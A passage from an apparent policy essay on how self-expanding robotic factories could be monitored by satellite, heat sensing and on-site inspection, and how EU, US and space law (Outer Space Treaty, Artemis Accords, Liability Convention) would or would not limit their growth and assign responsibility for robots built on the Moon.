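Satellite images have already exposed misleading claims about large industrial sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with their owners' announcements and finds inconsistencies. TechSpot reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates computing capacity from permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment.

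The most detailed lunar images come from NASA's orbiter, which shows half a metre per pixel at best, and India's Chandrayaan-2, which reaches 0.25 metres, according to the space writer Jatan Mehta in *A giant leap in orbital imagery is what we need*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL’s High-Resolution Telescope System to Usher in a New Era* (2025) describes a telescope for the American company Firefly that could show 0.2 metres from an altitude of 50 kilometres. Firefly's chief executive, Jason Kim, expects the commercial service to start in late 2026 at the earliest.

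In an image with 0.2-metre pixels, a two-metre robot is ten pixels long, so analysts could count robots in the open but not see what they were making. The canopy of NASA's growing factory would hide everything beneath it. Digging is easier to see, since a 100-ton seed that processes 1,400 tons of soil a year needs a pit about 2 metres deep and 22 metres square. Vehicle tracks last a very long time on the Moon because there is no wind or rain, so a robot convoy that left a declared site to start another would leave a trail. NASA's orbiter has photographed the Apollo astronauts' tracks.

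One complete picture of the Moon at 0.2 metres per pixel would contain about 950 trillion pixels. At one byte per pixel, a 622-megabit-per-second laser link would need 141 days to send it, and a factory that doubled every year would grow by 31% in that time. Software in orbit could reduce the delay by sending only what had changed. But the supply of images is not secure. NASA had approved no successor to its orbiter when Mehta reviewed the plans in *Moon Monday #250*, and India's orbiter will probably end normal operations by the end of the decade.

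Heat could reveal a site that is too well covered to photograph. This method works poorly by day, because a solar-powered factory mostly turns sunlight into heat that the bare ground would have produced anyway. At night the lunar ground cools to about −170°C and gives off roughly 6 watts per square metre, while a seed running at its full 1.7 megawatts would give off about 150 watts per square metre. NASA's orbiter carries a heat sensor with pixels a few hundred metres across, and even averaged over an area that large, the seed's heat would make the reading several times higher. A factory that shut down at night would be much harder to find this way.

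A site's power supply limits how much it can produce. Refining 51,200 tons a year would take about 870 megawatts in NASA's design, so inspectors would have reason to ask why a site had twice the area of solar panels it needed. But the chemical plant uses at least 80% of the power, so switching from making pumps to making missiles would barely change the total.

Inspectors need a declaration to compare all these observations with. *Prototyping a Lunar Registry of Missions, Objects, and Activities* (Cremer, 2024) outlines a public database for the non-profit group Open Lunar, with outside checks of the data and levels of access that vary by user. The database could list each factory's position and declared size.

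### Visiting the plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the closest precedent for inspecting private factories, because civilian chemical plants can make ingredients for weapons. India's CWC National Authority (2024) explains that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check a company's annual declaration and look for signs that the plant has made the most dangerous chemicals. Notice ranges from 24 hours for plants that handle those chemicals to five days for ordinary ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that inspectors can take samples and audit trade records, and that a country can request a surprise "challenge" inspection of another. No country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

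Companies accept the visits partly because the rules protect their secrets. Under *managed access*, a company can cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer screens if it gives inspectors another way to settle their concerns. Australia's 1994 chemical weapons law provides for managed access and makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment. The OPCW's chemical analysers have a "blinded" setting, which shows whether a sample contains a listed chemical but not what else is in it. In a robot factory, a similar scanner could compare parts with the approved designs and show inspectors only "match" or "no match".

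Inspections take a lot of labour. Britain collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons planned 200 industry inspections worldwide for 2025. At that rate, each of the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection would be visited once every 25 years on average. A factory that doubled in size every two years would grow about 6,000-fold in that time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that visits are already usable for data centres but cannot provide continuous monitoring.

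There are also limits to what inspectors could learn from equipment. A nerve agent plant usually needs corrosion-resistant vessels and special ventilation, which a chemist can recognise. But a general-purpose machine tool looks the same whether it last made a pump or a gun barrel, so inspectors would have to rely on job records, stored parts and finished machines. On the Moon, robots kept at the site would probably do the inspecting, if space law gave inspectors a right to enter. The robots would need cameras and chips made elsewhere.

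Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes an AI overseer on every probe that leaves the solar system. The overseer would stop a few catastrophic activities and might have to monitor every large industrial facility in a new colony. A simpler version could watch a lunar factory continuously and report only breaches. Forethought concedes that a bug shared by identical overseers would endanger every colony. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the overseer could enforce only a narrow set of rules.

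Plan A would confine AI-driven industrial growth to special zones that all participating countries monitor. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that such monitoring still requires trust in the initial declarations, the hardware and the inspectors. Nuclear inspections require the same kinds of trust, and they have still caught some cheating.

### Which mix would catch what

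Inspectors would look for three main things: undeclared factories, growth beyond a declared size, and undeclared products inside a declared factory. The last column of the table shows which entries are proposals for automated industry and which are comparisons with other fields.

| Method | Undeclared factory | Excess growth | Undeclared product | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | Misses it | Catches large amounts | Catches it only if metal goes missing | Comparison with nuclear plants |
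| Build-order screening | Misses it | Helps if inspectors add up the orders | Catches unapproved designs | Comparison with 3D printers and DNA |
| Input tracking | Works while the factory needs imports | Works while the factory needs imports | Rarely helps | Scher and Thiergart propose it for robots and components |
| Remote observation | Works well above ground | Works well | Rarely helps | Comparison with data centres |
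| On-site inspection | Works if inspectors know where to go | Works well | Works if inspectors can enter every room | Scher and Thiergart propose occasional visits, and Plan A proposes monitored zones |

Combining orbital images with input tracking is the best way to find undeclared factories. On the Moon, inspectors could also watch launches, because few rockets can land a seed. A factory in a lunar lava tube would be hidden from cameras, but it would still need a mine and either solar panels on the surface or a reactor. Inspectors are much less likely to find an undeclared factory once a declared one can make complete seeds, including the chips, and send them out by road.

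Growth beyond a declared size is the easiest breach to detect. The five seeds that a 1% weighing error could hide would be visible from orbit if the owner added them to the main site. A disc with the area of 512 seeds is 2.7 kilometres across, and adding five more would move its edge outward by 6.6 metres, or 13 pixels in the best images from NASA's orbiter. An owner could avoid detection by packing machines more tightly under the existing roof, so inspectors would still need to go inside occasionally.

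Undeclared products are the hardest to detect, because a factory can make them indoors from approved parts, with its normal supply of power and metal. If 1% of finished machines were weapons, scattered at random among the rest, inspectors who examined 300 machines would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But an owner would keep the weapons together in a locked room, and the 512 tons that a biased scale can hide would be enough for 51,200 drones of 10 kilograms each. Inspectors would need the right to inspect any room at short notice, and job records that the owner could not edit.

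## Which laws apply, on Earth and on the Moon?

An inspector needs legal authority to enter a locked room, and can order a factory to stop growing only if a law limits its growth. The main laws on machinery, AI and space do not limit how many machines a factory may build for itself. On Earth, they mostly regulate the safety of each machine. On the Moon, they hold governments responsible for what their companies do but leave most of the details to those governments.

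### European rules for machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, a company that makes machines for its own use has to meet the same safety requirements as one that sells them. The owner of a plant that built its own robots would therefore have to assess the risks of each type of robot and remove or reduce the dangers before using it.

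Some of the requirements cover "self-evolving" machines, whose behaviour changes as they learn. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must also record its software's safety decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. Where machines work together, the stop controls must be able to halt all the related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous.

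These rules would give people good control over a single robot but much less over the size of a fleet, because the manufacturer defines the task. If the task is to build furnaces, a controller that builds 1,000 of them is still doing its task. The regulation also defines "substantial modifications" as changes that create new dangers and call for new safeguards, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan them. The growth of a self-expanding factory is planned, so it would not count.

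Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless loaders, must have a supervisory function. It must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, warn them of danger, and let them stop the machine. The machine must not run while this function is off, so the rule works rather like a permit that stops a factory when contact fails. The regulation doesn't limit the number of machines per supervisor, so in principle one person could be responsible for thousands of robots, as long as each could send a warning and receive a stop command.

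Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves, but a European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories that need a check by an outside body, including safety components that learn. That requirement would cover learning software that stops a robot before it hits someone, but not learning software that decides how many robots to build, unless it also had a safety function.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems in uses that it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when something goes wrong, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including safety systems in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products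 that already have their own safety laws. The AI that keeps a factory's power station safe might therefore count as high-risk, while the AI that plans the factory's expansion might not.

The AI Act mentions self-replication only in its preamble, and only for software. The preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible risks of the most capable general-purpose AI. Developers of those models must assess and reduce such risks, but the Act does not require a factory owner who uses such a model to limit how many robots the factory builds.

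ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, applies to individual machines and installations. Its 2025 revision, the first since 2011, sets more precise requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops, and covers cyberattacks that could make a robot dangerous. Its main purpose is to protect people near the robots, so compliance would be easier for a plant with nobody on the floor, however fast the plant grew.

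### American rules and a proposed ban

American workplace law has a similar gap. The federal safety agency, OSHA, has no specific standard for robots. It relies on general rules, such as the requirement to cut off a machine's energy before anyone repairs it, and on the employer's duty to protect employees from recognised dangers. These rules protect no one in a plant without employees.

Some older laws do slow growth. Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a large source of air pollution or enlarges one substantially. Local authorities can refuse permission to build, and a grid operator can delay a new connection. These rules apply to a smelter whether people or robots run it. They would do much less to slow a clean plant in the desert that made its own solar power, and they do not apply on the Moon.

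The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, might cover some factory controllers. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying an AI system with any of six "precursor" traits.

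Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together name five of the bill's six traits: an AI system's ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, and modify its own functions. Neither these five traits nor Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions self-replication, although the sixth trait might cover it.

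The bill would therefore restrict a factory's software rather than its growth. Von Tiesenhausen's 1982 controller might be illegal because it modifies its own functions by adding new responses to its program. A factory with a simple, fixed controller could multiply freely. The bill might also be too broad to pass in its present form. Reason argues that it would outlaw today's leading AI models, because its sponsors have said that these models can hack computers and automate research. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

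A narrower bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* from the Office of Rep. Sherman, describes a research programme on monitoring and preventing self-replication in AI systems, along with traits such as self-preservation and ambition. The programme would produce methods for doing this but would not set limits, and it concerns AI systems rather than factories.

### Who has to supervise a lunar factory?

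The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has more than 110 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. The Orange County Bar Association's *Space Law 101* (2025) explains that under Article VI a government must authorise its companies' activities in space and provide "continuing supervision", usually through licences. The United States would therefore have to supervise a factory that SpaceX built on the Moon.

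The treaty does not define "continuing supervision", so one government might require live data from every machine while another might accept a letter once a year. Article VI would not forbid a regulator from reviewing a factory's licence only every five years, even if the factory doubled in size every two years and was therefore 5.7 times as large at each review as at the one before.

Article IX requires a government to consult others before starting an activity that it has reason to believe could cause harmful interference with theirs. Another government can also request a consultation. A growing factory could cause such interference by throwing up dust near a telescope or spreading over a site that another country planned to use. But the article sets no deadline and gives no government a veto. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites without first consulting other countries, leaving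 thousands of pieces of debris in orbit.

Article XII requires stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon to be open to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable notice so that both sides can agree on safety precautions and avoid disrupting normal work. Visits are useful for checking the size of a factory, but the notice gives its owner time to clear a locked room. It is also unclear whether a robot can be a country's representative, and a country with no lunar base might have nothing to offer in return. Inspection rights are much stronger under the Antarctic Treaty, whose main parties can inspect any station at any time.

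Article IV is one of the few rules in space law that would apply to a factory's products. It reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes and bans military bases and weapons tests there. It does not expressly ban making weapons parts, but a weapons factory would be hard to describe as peaceful.

No single U.S. agency clearly supervises a factory after it lands. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Key trends in outer space investment and activities* lists several departments that share the work, including State and Commerce, which control exports. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and reviews the cargo. That review could cover a 100-ton seed factory, but the robots the factory made on the Moon would not go through it.

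A gap in supervision would be the easiest to close, and officials have tried to close it. In 2023 the White House proposed dividing the approval of new space activities between the Commerce and Transportation departments, while a House bill would have given most of the work to Commerce. Morgan Lewis' *Exploring the Legal Frontier of Space and Satellite Innovation* (2025) reports that no legislation passed in that Congress and suggests that a hybrid approach might gain support later. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a process for activities that existing rules do not clearly cover. The order was meant to speed up approvals, so a process based on it might not examine growth closely.

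### Mining rights and safety zones

A factory needs the right to use its soil as well as permission to operate. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming any part of the Moon. The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of “space resources”* describes this as a barrier to exclusive mining claims, because a company cannot own the land it mines. Countries disagree about whether the company can own the metal it extracts.

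Since 2015, United States law has let citizens own, use and sell resources they extract in space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed their own laws. Hoffman's *The Hague Building Blocks* summarises what appears to be Japan's rule, that the resources belong to whoever takes possession of them intending to own them. These countries were responding to companies that wanted to sell water or metal. Their laws give a company rights over what it extracts but set no general limit on how much machinery it may make from it.

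By contrast, the Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and bars anyone from owning them while they are still in the ground. Article 4 also requires countries to use the Moon for the benefit of all (UNOOSA, 2023). Once mining was about to become feasible, the parties would set up an international system to manage it. One aim of that system would be "orderly and safe development", so it could limit a factory's growth. The agreement also opens lunar sites to visits without requiring reciprocity. But it has fewer than 20 parties, and they do not include the United States, China, Russia, India or Japan, which have all landed spacecraft on the Moon.

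More countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners launched in 2020. The accords state that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. They also provide for *safety zones*, areas around a site where other operators give notice and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. A zone should be temporary, and its size and scope should fit the work inside it.

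The owner of a self-expanding factory would have a reason to keep enlarging the zone around it. With a margin of one kilometre, the zone around NASA's 120-metre seed would cover 3.5 square kilometres. Once the factory had grown to the area of 512 seeds, the same margin would produce a zone of about 17.5 square kilometres, giving the owner influence over five times as much ground without claiming any of it. Near the poles, where sunlit ridges are scarce, one such zone could take up much of a good site.

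China and Russia have not signed the accords. *Unifying Outer Space* (Li, 2024) compares how the UN treaties, the American-led accords and the Chinese-led research station deal with ownership, interference and the lunar environment. If the two groups develop different practices, the operators of neighbouring factories might not agree on where one factory has to stop.

### A robot made on the Moon

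Suppose an American company lands robot A on the Moon. Robot A digs up regolith, refines the metal and builds robot B, which later drives into another country's rover and wrecks it.

If the company owns robot A and extracted the metal legally, American law would probably treat it as the owner of robot B too. A country that rejects private ownership of lunar resources might dispute this. Ownership is less clear in the 1980 NASA team's example of a leased factory that builds copies of itself from the customer's soil, because the company and the customer could both claim the copies.

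Under farm law, an animal's young normally belong to the mother's owner, but a farmer who rents a herd usually keeps the calves born during the lease unless the contract provides otherwise. A lease for a self-copying factory could settle who owns the copies in the same way. It would also have to cover any copies made by those copies, which the customer might build after the lease ends.

Patents could limit copying even if the customer owned the soil and the machine. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a farmer who bought patented soybeans could not grow new generations of seed from them without the patent holder's permission. The court left open what should happen when a product copies itself outside its buyer's control. Muzyka (2023) reasons similarly about space in *Space Products and Space-Made Products*, where a country's patent law is said to cover an entire space object on its register,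 so that making further copies of a patented device there without consent would infringe the patent. A patent holder might therefore be able to stop a factory from multiplying when a safety regulator could not. But patents would not restrain a factory owner who held them, and they usually expire after 20 years.

Liability for damage by robot B depends on whether it is a "space object". Under the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is liable for damage by its space objects and their component parts. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for or arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. Robot A clearly has a launching state, but nobody launched robot B.

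Muzyka finds that no binding rule settles the matter. Article VIII of the treaty protects ownership of objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body", which might include robot B. But lawyers disagree on whether "constructed" covers things made from lunar material or only things assembled from parts that came from Earth. The standard registration form doesn't resolve the question either, because its fields are for a launch date, a launch site and an orbit.

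The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, which brought together governments, companies and scholars, proposed a new category for things made in space from space resources. Its *Draft Building Blocks* calls such a thing a "space product" and defines a space object as one launched from Earth, which would exclude robot B. Leiden University's *Working Group hosted by IIASL adopts space resources provisions* (2019) reports that the group adopted its final text in November 2019, after four years of discussion. That text, which is a recommendation and not a treaty, uses the term "space-made product" and would give each country jurisdiction and control over the ones used in activities for which it is responsible.

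The table compares three ways to treat robot B.

| Treatment | Who has jurisdiction | Who is liable for the rover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of robot A | The country that registered robot A | Robot A's launching states, if at fault | Hard to defend once robot B works alone or robot A is scrap |
| A space object in its own right | The country that registers robot B | Unclear, because nobody launched it | Other countries may reject the registration |
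| A space-made product | The country responsible for the activity | Would need a further rule | No binding treaty uses the category |

Under the American Space Commerce Free Enterprise Act, a bill that never passed the US Congress, the choice between the first two would have depended on how independent the new machine is. As Muzyka describes the bill, a machine made in space would be a space object if it could operate without the machine that made it, and equipment otherwise. A robot with its own solar panels that left to start a new site would need its own registration. A million robots that could not work without the factory's central computer would all be equipment, so the register would show one object however large the factory grew.

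Treating robot B as part of robot A would give launching states a strong reason to care how many machines are built. A country that launched one robot for a foreign company could be liable for every machine descended from it. With Ellery's counter set at 13 generations, that could mean 1.59 million machines. The country would probably demand insurance, a limit on numbers, or both.

Even then, the rover's owner might get nothing. A launching state has to pay for damage on Earth whether or not anyone was at fault, but it has to pay for damage in space or on the Moon only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The American company could argue that its engineers had tested the controller properly and could not have foreseen the mistake. When a dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided in 2009, neither country made a claim under the convention.

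If robot B is not a space object, the Liability Convention might not apply. The rover's government could still rely on Article VI, which makes the United States responsible for its companies' activities. That argument is reasonable, but it would lead to negotiations between governments rather than a clear liability for damages. Muzyka suggests that countries can already reduce the uncertainty. Nothing in international law stops a government from recognising lunar-made parts as extensions of its space objects, and once it registers a machine, other countries have little ability to object.

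### New rules now or later

Nobody has built a self-expanding factory, so those who favor waiting say lawmakers would be guessing. According to a 2024 submission to the UN by Luxembourg and the Netherlands (UNOOSA, 2024), the Hague group considered it neither necessary nor feasible to regulate space resources comprehensively, and preferred to add rules step by step as technology and practice developed. A detailed law written today might miss a factory that grows without copying itself, or ban useful machines that turn out to be harmless.

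Overlapping rules could do harm too. *Regulating Outer Space* (2023) questions whether every gap in American space law needs filling, and warns that new regulations could have "domino effects" and set agencies against one another. A small company wanting to test one robot arm in orbit might need approval from several offices that disagreed. Some legal scholars would rely more on what countries do in practice. *Deriving Meaning Through Treaty Interpretation* discusses the view that countries can correct a treaty's flaws by how they later apply it, without writing a new one.

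The case for acting early is that factories could grow substantially while rules are being made. The European Commission proposed the Machinery Regulation in April 2021, and it applies from January 2027. In that time, a factory that doubled every year would grow more than 50-fold, and a lunar factory that doubled every two years would grow about sevenfold. International rules take longer. A UN working group on space resources began a five-year plan in 2022 to recommend principles, which no country would have to follow. Waiting for law to develop from practice also favours whoever builds first, because the first owner's way of operating becomes the practice.

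The Moon Agreement is a warning to supporters of both early rules and step-by-step rules. It set broad principles in advance and postponed the details until mining was nearly feasible, but the countries that could reach the Moon did not join. Another comprehensive treaty could easily fail in the same way, especially since Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Roll Call.

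A few narrow rules look more achievable. Governments could agree that a machine made on the Moon has the same legal status as the machine that made it, so that someone is always responsible for it. They could also write limits on growth into the licences that Article VI already requires. For example, a licence might allow a 100-ton seed to grow to 1,600 tons, which is four doublings, or about eight years at the rate in NASA's growth table. The owner would then have to apply again, and the regulator would have evidence of how the factory had behaved.

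A company could try to avoid such a limit by moving to a country with looser rules, as shipowners do when they register their ships in Panama or Liberia. But it would still need a rocket to deliver the seed, and the country that launched the seed would share liability for it. That country could refuse to launch a seed without a limit.
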